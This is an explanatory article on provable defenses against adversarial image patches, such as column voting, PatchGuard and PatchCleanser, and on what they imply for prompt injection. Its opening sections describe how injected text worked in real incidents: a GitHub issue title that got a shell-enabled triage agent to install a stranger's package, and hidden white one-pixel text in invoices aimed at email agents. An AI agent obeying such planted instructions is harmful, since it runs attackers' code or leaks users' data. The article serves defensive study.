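# Provable guarantees against localized input corruption and their limits for prompt injection

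## What is a localized attack, and what does it mean to prove a defense against one?

In a localized attack on a machine-learning system, the attacker can change a limited part of the input in any way but leaves the rest alone. The longest-studied case is the adversarial patch, a small region of an image whose pixels the attacker can set to any values. The defender does not know where the patch is. A newer case is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material that a language model reads so that the model will follow it as if the user had written it. For some image classifiers (programs that assign a label such as "panda" to a picture), researchers can prove that no patch up to a given size will change the label. Whether similar proofs can protect language models now matters in practice, because people let these models read their email, browse the web and run commands on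 their computers.

### A sticker and a sentence

*Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) dates the first trained patches to 2017. The attacker pastes a square of arbitrary pixels onto a photograph, computes how each pixel in the square affects the classifier's confidence in the label the attacker wants, and adjusts the pixels slightly to raise that confidence. The attacker repeats this many times with the square at random places, angles and sizes, so that the patch still works when photographed from a different position. The attacker can print the patch as a sticker or poster and needs no access to the victim's computer, but people can see the patch. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows product photographs with tag-like patches that misled online shops'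 image search, pushing the correct item down to second place at Taobao and out of the top two at JD.com.

Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, a language model's inability to reliably separate instructions from material to work on. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched web page as one stream of text. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat this missing separation as the root cause and credit the programmer Simon Willison with coining the name in September 2022. They distinguish direct injection, in which the user attacks the application, from indirect injection, in which an outsider plants the text in a page, document or email and the user is the victim. From here on, prompt injection means the indirect kind.

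The harm a planted sentence can do depends on what the model can do. A chatbot may give a bad answer, but an agent may send money or run a program. An agent is a language model that calls tools, reads their outputs and takes further actions over several steps.

A case from February 2026 shows that one line of text can be enough to attack an AI agent. Cline is a coding assistant whose code is hosted on GitHub, where any user can open an "issue" (a bug report or request). In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent to sort new issues automatically. Willison (2026) explains that the agent had permission to run shell commands and that its prompt included the title of each new issue. A title that imitated an error message and told the agent to install a certain package could therefore get it to run a stranger's code.

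The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the flaw on February 9. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited it eight days later, and describes a chain of prompt injection, a poisoned build cache and weak handling of credentials. According to Cline's post-mortem, quoted by skybrian (2026), someone used a compromised publishing credential at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17 to release version 2.3.0 of the Cline package. The release had one added script, which installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machine of anyone who downloaded it. Cline replaced the package about eight hours later, after roughly 4,000 downloads, a figure that LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes from the grith.ai blog. The damage was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline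 found no malicious code in the release, but whoever held the credential could have released something much more harmful.

Unlike a sticker, planted text can be invisible to people. In October 2026, Sublime Security observed fake invoices for around $88,000 that carried a second message, meant for AI agents that read email. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the senders set this message in white one-pixel type and encoded it in special Unicode characters, which models can read even where an application displays nothing. This is evidence that someone attempted an attack, but not that an agent was hijacked. Planted text does not always come from criminals. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud promised to stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data, which it had done to combat abuse of its service, according to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting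 AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026).

### What the attacker may change

A proof of safety has to begin with a threat model, which specifies exactly what the attacker may change, how much of it, and what the attacker knows. The limit on how much the attacker may change is called the corruption budget.

For a patch, the threat model fits in one line. Let x be the original image, written as a grid of pixel values. Let r be a grid of the same size with a 1 at every pixel inside the patch and a 0 everywhere else, and let z be any image at all. The classifier then receives

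x' = (1 − r)·x + r·z,

where the dot means that the grids are multiplied pixel by pixel. Take a strip of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and a patch over the middle two, so that r is 0, 1, 1, 0. If the attacker chooses black and white for the patch, the result is 0.2, 0, 1, 0.4. The outer pixels keep their old values exactly, and the inner ones keep nothing.

The budget restricts r and leaves z free. Usually r may be any square of a fixed size, anywhere in the picture. A proof against such squares also holds against a sticker of any shape that fits inside one, because an attacker who controls a square can leave some of its pixels unchanged. The proof does not hold against two stickers at opposite corners, or against faint noise spread over the whole picture. The attacker is usually assumed to have full knowledge of the classifier, its internal weights and the defense.

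An attacker has far more choices for a patch's contents than for its location. A square patch n pixels wide fits into a picture m pixels wide at (m − n + 1)² places, so a 5-pixel patch in a 32-pixel picture has 784 possible locations, which a computer can check one by one. The patch's 25 pixels, with three color values each and 256 levels per value, allow 256⁷⁵ different contents, a number with 181 digits. Any proof therefore has to cover all possible contents without checking each one.

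Text needs a slightly different formula. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write the honest text as t₁, …, tₙ. An attacker who can insert a span of up to m tokens picks a position i and a span z, and the model reads

t₁, …, tᵢ, z₁, …, zₘ, tᵢ₊₁, …, tₙ.

Inserting text makes the input longer and shifts everything after the insertion, whereas an attack on an image leaves the pixel grid the same size. If the attacker overwrites existing tokens instead, the same formula applies as for images, with tokens in place of pixels.

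The budget can also count whole documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches passages from a collection and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. If the system fetches k passages, d₁ to dₖ, the attacker may replace up to c of them with passages of any content. A budget of one passage in ten differs from a budget of fifty tokens because the bad passage can be as long as the system permits.

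Described this way, the two attacks look much alike. In both, the attacker has complete control over a bounded part of the input, the defender does not know which part, and the rest is untouched. If a classifier can recognize a panda from the parts of a photograph that the sticker doesn't cover, perhaps a language model can answer a question from the passages that nobody has tampered with. Sometimes the defender knows roughly where the attack will be, as with the issue title in Cline's prompt, but in a long web page or a full mailbox, nobody can say in advance which sentence is malicious.

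### Why surviving known attacks is not enough

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) showed how misleading it can be to judge a defense by attacking it and counting how often it holds. The paper examined two published defenses that clean up a picture before the classifier sees it. Local Gradient Smoothing dims areas where brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel, as it does inside a typical patch. Digital Watermarking blanks out dense clusters of pixels that have an unusually strong influence on the classifier's error.

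Both defenses seemed to work against patches optimized for the undefended classifier. With a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, the classifier still labeled 78% of the pictures correctly behind Local Gradient Smoothing and 56% behind Digital Watermarking. Chiang and colleagues then optimized the patches again to account for the cleaning step. Accuracy dropped to 14% and 13%, and to 3% and 5% with a patch of 60 by 60 pixels. The attack was simple. The blanking step has no usable gradient (the quantity that tells an attacker which way to adjust each pixel), so they computed gradients as if the step left the picture unchanged, an approximation that the designers of Local Gradient Smoothing had claimed it could resist. They also placed patches only in the corners, which is a weaker attack than the threat model usually allows.

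This problem affects all experimental evaluations, not just those of the two weak defenses. A defender wants to know how the system performs against the worst patch the threat model allows, but experiments only measure how it performs against the worst patch someone has found. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a later attack can lower that bound.

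A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no attack within the threat model can change a stated property of the output, such as the label. Chiang and colleagues used interval arithmetic to construct the first certificates against patches. They fix a location, let every pixel there take any value from 0 to 1, and compute the lowest and highest values that could result at each layer of the network. If the true label's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other label's highest possible score, no content at that location can give another label a higher score. They repeat this calculation for every location.

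Any picture that passes this check is safe from the patch attack, but some safe pictures fail it because the computed intervals are wider than what a real patch could achieve. According to Zhou and colleagues, the interval method can only certify low-resolution pictures, and the mainstream defenses either classify partial views of the picture and take a vote, or cover the patch with masks.

### What the percentages count

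Suppose a classifier without any defense correctly labels 85 of 100 test photographs. With the defense on and no attacker present, it correctly labels 80, so its clean accuracy is 80%, five percentage points lower than without the defense.

The tester then runs the certification check, which succeeds for 54 photographs. The classifier mislabels four of these, so for them the proof shows only that a patch cannot change the wrong label. The other 50 are both correct and certified, so the certified accuracy is 50%. Another 30 photographs have a correct label but no proof. If the tester attacks those and fools the classifier on 12, accuracy under that attack is 68%. The true worst-case accuracy is somewhere between 50% and 68%.

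Published percentages do not always use the same denominator. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchGuard, an early certified defense, could certify 47.6% of the pictures it labeled correctly in one experiment on the ImageNet collection. The invented classifier would score 62.5% by this count (50 out of 80), although its certified accuracy is 50% of all pictures. Zhou and colleagues also describe the remaining 52.4% as open for attack, but "without a proof" would be more exact, since some of those pictures may be safe.

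The certificates in this example guarantee certified recovery, which means that the system returns the correct output even under attack. Under the formal definition that Zhou and colleagues use, the system must return the true label for the original image and for every image x' that the threat model allows. For services that display several results, such as a shop's image search, they require only that the true label appear among the first k.

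Certified detection is a weaker guarantee. The system may raise an alarm instead of answering, and the proof establishes only that an attack either fails or sets off the alarm. Every photograph with a recovery proof already meets this condition, and others may too, so suppose the count rises from 50 to 70. On the 20 additional photographs, an attacker cannot make the system output a wrong label but may still be able to stop it from answering. That may be acceptable in a warehouse that can send a doubtful parcel to a human inspector, but an alarm is less useful to a car in traffic. False alarms also lower clean accuracy, which falls from 80% to 75% if the detector rejects five unattacked photographs that the classifier would have labeled correctly.

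### A proof, an average and a promise

A certificate for a photograph of a panda proves that no attack using an allowed patch can succeed on that photograph. It doesn't cover any other photograph, even one of the same panda taken a second later.

Certified accuracy summarizes many such proofs to estimate how often the check would succeed on new photographs of the same kind. With only 100 photographs, the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction. A certified accuracy of 50% means that half the photographs tested are certified to resist every allowed patch, not that each one has an even chance of resisting an attack. An attacker who can choose the target will pick a photograph that isn't certified.

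A guarantee about a deployed system assumes that new images resemble the test images and that the attacker stays within the budget, and no test set can establish either assumption. The definition of certified recovery also starts from an unattacked image and its true label. A deployed camera may capture an unlabeled image that already contains a patch, so certificates issued on live inputs need a separate argument. For text, even the budget can be hard to justify. Any user could open an issue in Cline's repository, so a proof that allowed for only one hostile issue would have relied on a limit that nobody enforced.

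## How does voting over partial views of an image limit a patch?

A small patch leaves most narrow slices of a picture untouched, so a defender can classify each slice separately and return the most common label. The defender can calculate in advance how many slices a patch of a given size could touch. If the winning label leads by a wide enough margin, no patch of that size can change the result. This voting approach replaced interval arithmetic, the basis of the first certificates, which required analyzing the network itself.

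### Why interval arithmetic did not scale

Chiang and colleagues got their certificates by tracking ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. In most layers, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a is the brightness of a pixel under the patch and b is the brightness of a pixel outside it, which is 0.5. Since a can be anything from 0 to 1, the unit's output lies between −1.5 and 0.5.

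These ranges grow too wide because the method treats each one as independent of the others. If two units both output the same value between 0 and 1, a third unit that subtracts one from the other always outputs 0, but interval arithmetic gives it a range from −1 to 1. These errors add up over many layers, until the ranges for the right label and a wrong one overlap even though no patch could make the classifier confuse them.

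Chiang and colleagues trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow, which greatly reduced their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, their best network had a certified accuracy of 30.3% against 5-by-5 patches. Its clean accuracy was 47.8%, though the same architecture can reach about 89%.

The method is also slow because the number of locations to check grows quickly with picture size, from 784 for a 5-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 to 37,249 for a 32-pixel patch on a typical ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide. Training repeats these checks for every picture. Chiang and colleagues estimated that training their largest network on all locations would take almost 15 days even for CIFAR-10, so they trained it on a sample of locations and checked all of them only at the end. They thought the defense was unlikely to scale to ImageNet, which has 1,000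 classes.

### Counting the votes a patch can change

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, showed how to certify a label without analyzing the network. They built on their earlier defense against attackers who change scattered pixels. That defense classifies an image many times, each time keeping only a few randomly chosen pixels, and returns the most common label. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the best version kept 45 of 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels, so the defender can try only a sample of them, and the certificate holds only with high probability.

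The pixels of a patch are adjacent, so the defender can make the patch overlap fewer views by keeping adjacent pixels in each view. In an 8-by-8 picture with a 3-by-3 patch, four pixels chosen at random include at least one corrupted pixel 46% of the time, while a 2-by-2 block overlaps the patch only 25% of the time. There are only 64 such blocks (if blocks may wrap around the edges), so the defender can try every one. Trying them all removes the randomness, which is why the method is called derandomized smoothing, and makes the certificate exact.

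The version that worked best removes everything from the picture except a column, a full-height vertical strip b pixels wide. Running a model on an input with part of it removed is called ablation. The defender first trains a base classifier on pictures ablated in this way. To label a new picture w pixels wide, the defender makes w copies. The first copy shows only the column at the left edge, and in each later copy the column starts one pixel further to the right. Columns that run off the right edge continue at the left. The base classifier labels every copy, each label counts as one vote, and the label with the most votes is the answer.

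Now suppose that the picture contains a patch m pixels wide whose left edge is at position i. A column that starts at position i − b or earlier ends before the patch begins, and one that starts at i + m or later begins after the patch ends. Only the starting positions from i − b + 1 to i + m − 1 produce a column that touches the patch, so the number of affected columns is at most

Δ = m + b − 1.

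For a 2-pixel-wide patch and 3-pixel-wide columns, Δ is 4, so the patch can appear in at most 4 copies. In the remaining copies, any base classifier, however complicated, receives the same pixels as it would without the patch, so its vote stays the same.

Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning label on the clean picture, and n₂ the number for the runner-up. In the worst case, all Δ affected columns voted for the winner and the patch switches all of them to the runner-up. The winner then has n₁ − Δ votes and the runner-up has n₂ + Δ. The winner is still ahead if n₁ − Δ > n₂ + Δ, which is the same as

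n₁ > n₂ + 2Δ.

The lead must exceed twice the number of affected columns because each vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up shrinks the lead by two. Labels in third place or lower start with no more votes than the runner-up, so they cannot overtake the winner either.

A 32-by-32 patch covers 2% of a picture 224 pixels wide. With columns 19 pixels wide, Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100. If 165 columns vote for "panda", 40 for "sloth bear" and the remaining 19 for other labels, the lead is 125. The label is certified, because even the worst patch would leave "panda" ahead by 115 to 90. With 150 votes to 60, the lead is only 90. A patch might turn this into 100 to 110, so the label is not certified, although perhaps no real patch could switch so many votes.

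The height of the patch does not affect this calculation. A certificate against 32-by-32 squares therefore also holds against a full-height strip 32 pixels wide, which covers 14% of the image. A thin line across the full width touches every column, so the certificate does not hold against it.

The defender uses the patch size only when checking the lead, so one trained classifier can provide certificates for many sizes. With 19-pixel columns, however, a patch 94 pixels wide cannot be certified, because it touches 112 columns and the winner would need a lead of more than 224 when there are only 224 votes. A second patch also makes certification much harder. Two 32-pixel patches can touch 100 columns, so the winner would need a lead of more than 200. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticizes this reliance on an assumed patch size and placement, citing medical images, in which artifacts may be irregular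 or spread over several regions.

Levine and Feizi also allowed the base classifier to abstain or to vote for several labels at once. The proof still works because each column can change any label's count by at most one. On MNIST, where many columns show only black background, the change raised certified accuracy from 22% to 53% on the pictures used for tuning, but it made little difference on CIFAR-10.

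With 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10, column voting had a certified accuracy of 57.6% and a clean accuracy of 83.8%, both far above the interval method's. On MNIST, the interval method still had the higher certified accuracy, at 60.4% to column voting's 52.4%. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of images against a patch covering about 2% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%. The certified figure is low, but it is about the same as the 14% that Local Gradient Smoothing retained under the adapted attack, and no patch attack of that size can lower the certified figure.

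### The same limit inside the network

Voting limits a patch's influence because each column contributes at most one vote to any label. With an average, a single corrupted score can control the result. For example, averaging nine scores of 5 with one score of 1,000 gives about 105. Secure aggregation means combining partial results so that a few corrupted ones have bounded influence. *DetectorGuard* (2021) lists clipping large values, masking suspicious ones, and taking a majority vote as the usual choices for image classifiers. The partial results can also come from other inputs, such as a set of documents that a language model reads one at a time.

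*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea inside the classifier. A convolutional network, the standard type of image classifier at the time, first computes a grid of local features. Each feature can be expressed as a set of scores that measure the evidence for every label in one region of the picture. The network then averages these scores over the grid. A feature's receptive field is the region of the picture that can influence it. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a typical ImageNet picture, so even a small patch can influence most of the features.

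The researchers tested this with patches covering 3% of each picture. The share of local features that favored a wrong label rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the final label was wrong for 99.9% of the pictures. The patches also produced extremely large values, which dominated the average.

Xiang and colleagues limited the damage by using BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 with smaller filters and a receptive field of 17 by 17 pixels. If a patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide and neighboring receptive fields are s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most (p + r − 1)/s features in each direction, rounded up. With s = 1, this is the column formula. For BagNet, s is 8, so a 32-pixel patch can affect at most 6 by 6 features in a grid of 26 by 26, or about 5% of the grid.

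The secure aggregation step is robust masking. For each label, the defender sets negative evidence to zero, finds the window that contains the most evidence for that label, deletes the evidence in that window and adds up the rest. The defender then predicts the label with the highest remaining total.

Suppose an image produces a single row of seven features, and the masking window is two features wide. The evidence for "panda" is 4, 5, 3, 6, 4, 5, 3, and the evidence for "sloth bear" is 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1. An attacker who controls the third and fourth features sets the panda evidence there to 0 and the bear evidence to 50 each. Adding up the evidence now gives 103 for the bear and 21 for the panda. Robust masking removes the window with the most evidence for each class. For the bear, that is the attacker's window, which leaves 3. For the panda, it is a window worth 9, which leaves 12, so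 the prediction is still "panda".

The attacker cannot do better by making the patch less conspicuous. Let t be the evidence for a wrong label outside the attacker's window, and let e be the evidence the attacker puts inside it, for a total of t + e. The defender deletes the window with the most evidence for that label, which must contain at least e, so at most t remains for any value of e.

At worst, the attacker erases all evidence for the true label in one window, and the defender then deletes a second window of uncorrupted evidence for it. A picture is certified if, for every possible location of the attacker's window, the true label's remaining evidence is higher than t for every wrong label. The row of seven passes this test because, across the six possible locations, the panda is left with at least 11 and the bear with at most 5.

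Robust masking can certify some images that the 2Δ rule cannot, because it considers where the votes are. Xiang and colleagues give an example with eleven votes in a row, in which every third vote is wrong, so the right label leads 8 to 3. If a patch can change three adjacent votes, the 2Δ rule requires a lead of more than 6, and the lead here is 5. But any three adjacent votes include one that is already wrong, so the attacker can switch only two, and the right label still wins 6 to 5.

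On ImageNet, PatchGuard had a certified accuracy of 26.0% against patches covering 2% of the image. This fell to 13.3% when BagNet was trained without masking out the strongest evidence for the true label. Clean accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 76.1% for an undefended ResNet-50. Nearly all of this loss came from restricting each feature to a small part of the image, since BagNet has a clean accuracy of only 56.5% even without robust masking.

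### Transformers as base classifiers

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) kept the column vote and its proof but replaced the convolutional network used as the base classifier with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes every pixel, even when more than nine tenths of the picture is blank, and it needs many layers to combine information from distant parts of the visible column. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares and turns each one into a token, much as a language model does with pieces of words. In every layer, each token can draw on information from all the others.

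The defender can therefore leave out the tokens for blank squares. The remaining tokens still carry their positions, so the transformer loses no information. With squares of 16 pixels, a 224-pixel picture has 196 tokens, and a 19-pixel column touches at most 42 of them.

The table shows the ImageNet results that Salman and colleagues report for patches covering 2% of the picture. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, and ViT-B is a larger one. The last column gives the time needed to classify 1,024 pictures.

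| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | none | 0.67 |
| ViT-B, undefended | 81.8% | none | 0.95 |
| Derandomized smoothing, as first published | 44.4% | 14.0% | 149.5 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 3.05 |
| Column vote, ResNet-50, 19-pixel columns | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| Column vote, ViT-S, 19-pixel columns | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
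| Column vote, ViT-B, 19-pixel columns | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| Column vote, ViT-B, 37-pixel columns | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| Column vote, ViT-B, every tenth 19-pixel column | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

ViT-S and ResNet-50 are similar in size, so the difference between 18.3% and 31.6% is mostly due to the architecture. Some of the progress since 2020 came from changes in training, however. Salman and colleagues obtained the 18.3% by stopping the ResNet-50's training earlier and raised it to 27% by training on wider columns, so the first published result had understated how well column voting works.

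If the columns are widened to 37 pixels, the same patch touches 68 of them instead of 50, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 136 votes. But each vote is based on almost twice as much of the image and is more often right. On ImageNet, these two effects canceled out for certified accuracy, while clean accuracy rose by almost four percentage points. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy dropped steeply once columns were wider than about 4 of the 32 pixels.

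To get PatchGuard's 26.0%, the defender must choose the size of the deleted window in advance, which the vote does not require. A model prepared for 2% patches certifies no pictures against 3% patches, but choosing too large a window reduces the share of certified pictures only slightly. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 83.0% of pictures against 3% patches with a window of the right size, and 81.8% with a window meant for 4.5% patches.

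### How much a small part has to show

The proof is valid for every picture and every base classifier, but it is only useful if a small part of the picture is usually enough to find the right label. In the example with 19-pixel columns and a 32-pixel patch, each vote is based on 8.5% of the picture, and the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes out of 224. If only two labels receive votes, the winner needs at least 163, or 73%. If the other votes are scattered over many labels, a little under half can be enough.

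Column voting works better when the labels are easy to tell apart. On ImageNette, which has ten distinct classes, including churches, golf balls and garbage trucks, the original version had a clean accuracy of 92.1% and a certified accuracy of 79.1% against patches covering 2% of the image. On the full ImageNet, which has the same kind of photographs, the figures were 44.4% and 14.0%. Its labels include many dog breeds, and a narrow strip may show that a picture contains a dog without showing which breed it is.

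Certification also depends on the size of the object. A bird 60 pixels wide appears in only 78 of the 224 columns. Even if all 78 vote correctly and every other column abstains, the right label leads by fewer than the 101 votes needed. The image can be certified only if columns without the bird also vote for the right label, for example because the background suggests it. The certificate would be just as valid, but it would depend partly on the background.

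The same shortage of information explains the loss of clean accuracy. Even when there is no attacker, the defended classifier does not use how the columns fit together. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues that in all defenses that rely on small receptive fields, the restriction that limits the number of corrupted features also limits what each feature can contribute. Better base classifiers have reduced the loss but not removed it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared three transformer-based voting defenses on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches and found clean accuracies between 69.3% and 71.4% and certified accuracies between 38.3% and 41.4%. In the same study, a defense that hides only one or two blocks of the image at a time had a clean accuracy of 81.4%.

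Some questions can't be answered from any small part of an image. For example, no 19-pixel column shows both of two people standing at opposite edges of a photograph, so the base classifier can only guess whether they are wearing the same uniform. Counting its 224 guesses doesn't help, because none of them is based on seeing both uniforms.

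## How does covering the patch with masks give a guarantee for any classifier?

Hiding the region that contains the patch removes the attack, whatever the patch shows. The defender does not know where the patch is, but can make copies of the image with masks in enough different places that at least one copy must have the patch hidden. Every masked copy still shows most of the picture, so the classifier can relate distant parts of it, which it cannot do when it votes on narrow columns. The hard part is working out which copy is free of the patch. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) solved this in *PatchCleanser* with a second round of masks and proved that their method works for any image classifier.

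### Masks that cover every possible patch

A mask is a block that hides one region of the picture. A set of masks is a covering mask set if any allowed patch lies wholly inside at least one of them. The defender could use one patch-sized mask for every possible location, but for a 32-pixel patch the classifier would have to run on 37,249 masked copies of the picture. Masks larger than the patch reduce the number needed.

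To see how large they must be, consider a single row of pixels, numbered from 0. The masks are m pixels wide and start at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, where s is called the stride. The patch is p pixels wide. The mask that starts at s contains a patch that starts at s, but a patch that starts one pixel earlier sticks out on the left, so the mask that starts at 0 has to contain that one. The patch ends at pixel s + p − 2, and the mask ends at pixel m − 1. The mask is therefore just wide enough when

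m = p + s − 1.

The same calculation applies to every pair of neighboring masks.

In practice, the defender first decides how many masks to use. A 32-pixel patch can start at 193 positions along one side of a 224-pixel picture. With six mask positions per side, the stride is 193/6 rounded up, or 33 pixels, and each mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last one starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it ends at the edge of the picture. This gives 36 square masks, each hiding 8% of the picture. With only two positions per side, there would be four masks, each 128 pixels wide and hiding a third of the picture.

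### Two rounds of masking

The classifier usually gives all 36 masked copies the same label when there is no attack. If the image contains an attacker's patch, at least one mask covers it completely, but often only one does. The attacker may then be able to change the labels of the other 35 copies, so a majority vote would not be safe.

PatchCleanser uses the following procedure, called double masking:

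1. Classify the 36 copies that have one mask each. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each mask whose copy got a different label, add each of the 36 masks to it in turn, and classify the results. If they all get the same label that the copy had with one mask, return that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

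Suppose a patch on a photograph of a panda makes the classifier label 34 of the masked copies "sloth bear" and one "koala". It labels the remaining copy, whose mask hides the patch, "panda". In step 2, the defender tests the "koala" mask by adding a second mask to that copy, trying each mask in turn. One of these hides the patch, and if the label then changes to "panda", the "koala" mask fails the test. When the defender tests the mask that hides the patch, the patch stays hidden wherever the second mask goes. If the classifier still labels the picture "panda" each time, the defense outputs "panda".

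### Why the answer must be correct

The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. This includes pairing a mask with itself, which is the same as using one mask.

Assume that a picture meets this condition and that an attacker then adds a patch. Let M be a mask that hides the whole patch. Any copy that includes M is identical to the corresponding copy of the clean picture, so the classifier labels it correctly. This rules out a wrong answer at each step:

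- In step 1, the copy masked by M has the correct label. If all copies agree, they agree on the correct label.
- In step 2, suppose that another mask, A, gives a wrong label. One of the copies used to test A is masked by both A and M. Its label is correct and so differs from the label under A alone, which means that A fails the test.
- In step 3, suppose that the most common label is wrong. Then M disagreed with it in step 1, so the defender tested M in step 2. Every copy in that test includes M and has the correct label, so M passed and the procedure never reached step 3.

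The procedure always returns the correct label. The proof makes no assumption about the patch's contents or how the classifier works, so the defender can use the most accurate classifier available. The proof also applies to inputs other than images, as long as the defender can hide parts of them.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A picture that fails it may still be safe, because there may be no real patch that can exploit the pair of masks that causes the error. Checking the condition requires the clean picture and its true label, so the check measures the defense on test pictures but does not certify an input that may already contain a patch.

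With 36 masks there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks, so certifying a picture takes 666 runs of the classifier. Classifying a picture takes only 36 runs if all the copies agree. Each mask the defender tests in step 2 adds at most 35 more runs, but the total never exceeds 666.

Xiang and colleagues also give a version of the second round that needs fewer runs of the classifier. The defender picks two masks whose copies have different labels, applies both masks at once, and discards one of them according to the result. If one of the two is M, the copy with both masks has the correct label, the same as M's, so the defender keeps M. The defender repeats this until all the remaining masks agree. Each comparison eliminates a mask, so there are at most 35 comparisons and 71 runs in total. The certificate is the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower because a single comparison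 can lead the defender to accept a wrong label on an unattacked picture.

### How much double masking can certify

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the picture. The same transformer without a defense had an accuracy of 84.8%, so the defense lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The column vote with a transformer of the same size had reached a certified accuracy of only 38.3%. A small part of this difference is due to extra training data, without which PatchCleanser's clean accuracy was 82.5% and its certified accuracy was 61.1%.

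Double masking certifies a picture only if the classifier labels all 666 masked copies correctly, whereas a column vote can tolerate many wrong votes. Double masking still certifies more pictures because two masks leave at least 83% of the picture visible, compared with 8.5% in a 19-pixel column.

Training on masked pictures also helps. When Xiang and colleagues hid two random 128-pixel squares in each training picture, certified accuracy rose from 41.6% to 53.0% for a ResNet and from 59.4% to 62.1% for the vision transformer. A later training method, Greedy Cutout, searches for the masks that most impair classification.

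Unlike a column vote, double masking requires the defender to choose a patch size before classifying anything, because the size of the masks depends on it. If the real patch is larger than expected, the guarantee no longer holds. Overestimating the size barely affects clean accuracy, but it gradually lowers certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of pictures with masks built for a 64-pixel patch, and 20.5% with masks built for a 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the picture.

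The defender can also add masks for other shapes. Rectangles that cover up to 1% of the picture come in thousands of shapes, including the thin horizontal line that defeats a column vote. Xiang and colleagues showed that each of these shapes fits inside at least one of six rectangles. They certified 49.8% of 500 test pictures against any such shape, compared with 68.2% against 1% squares alone.

For two patches, each mask in the set becomes a pair of masks, and certification requires checking combinations of up to four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square on the same number of pictures.

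### Masking features instead of pixels

PatchCleanser's main drawback is that it is slow. On one graphics processor, it took 672 milliseconds to classify an ImageNet picture, while the undefended transformer took 17. Using four masks instead of 36 cut this to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3% because the masks had to be larger.

Most of this computation is repetitive, since the classifier processes nearly the same picture many times. PatchCURE avoids much of the repetition by splitting the network in two. The first part runs once on the whole picture and produces a grid of features. The defender then masks the features instead of the pixels, and only the second part runs on each masked copy of the grid.

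Masking features would not be safe in an ordinary vision transformer, because all tokens exchange information and a patch could corrupt every feature before the defender masks any of them. PatchCURE therefore lets tokens in the first part of the model exchange information only within small groups. In one version, the groups are 14 strips, each 16 pixels wide and as long as the picture. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most three adjacent strips, so if each set of three adjacent strips fits inside at least one mask, at least one masked copy hides all the corrupted features. The double-masking proof then applies to features instead of pixels.

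The transformer used here has 12 layers, and the defender can split it after any of them. The table shows the results Xiang and colleagues report for a 2% patch on ImageNet, all without extra training data. The speeds were measured on a single workstation graphics processor.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, undefended | 83.7% | none | 191.7 |
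| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, fastest version | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel strips, split after layer 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, 32-pixel strips, split after layer 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, 16-pixel strips, split after layer 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| Column vote, most robust version | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |

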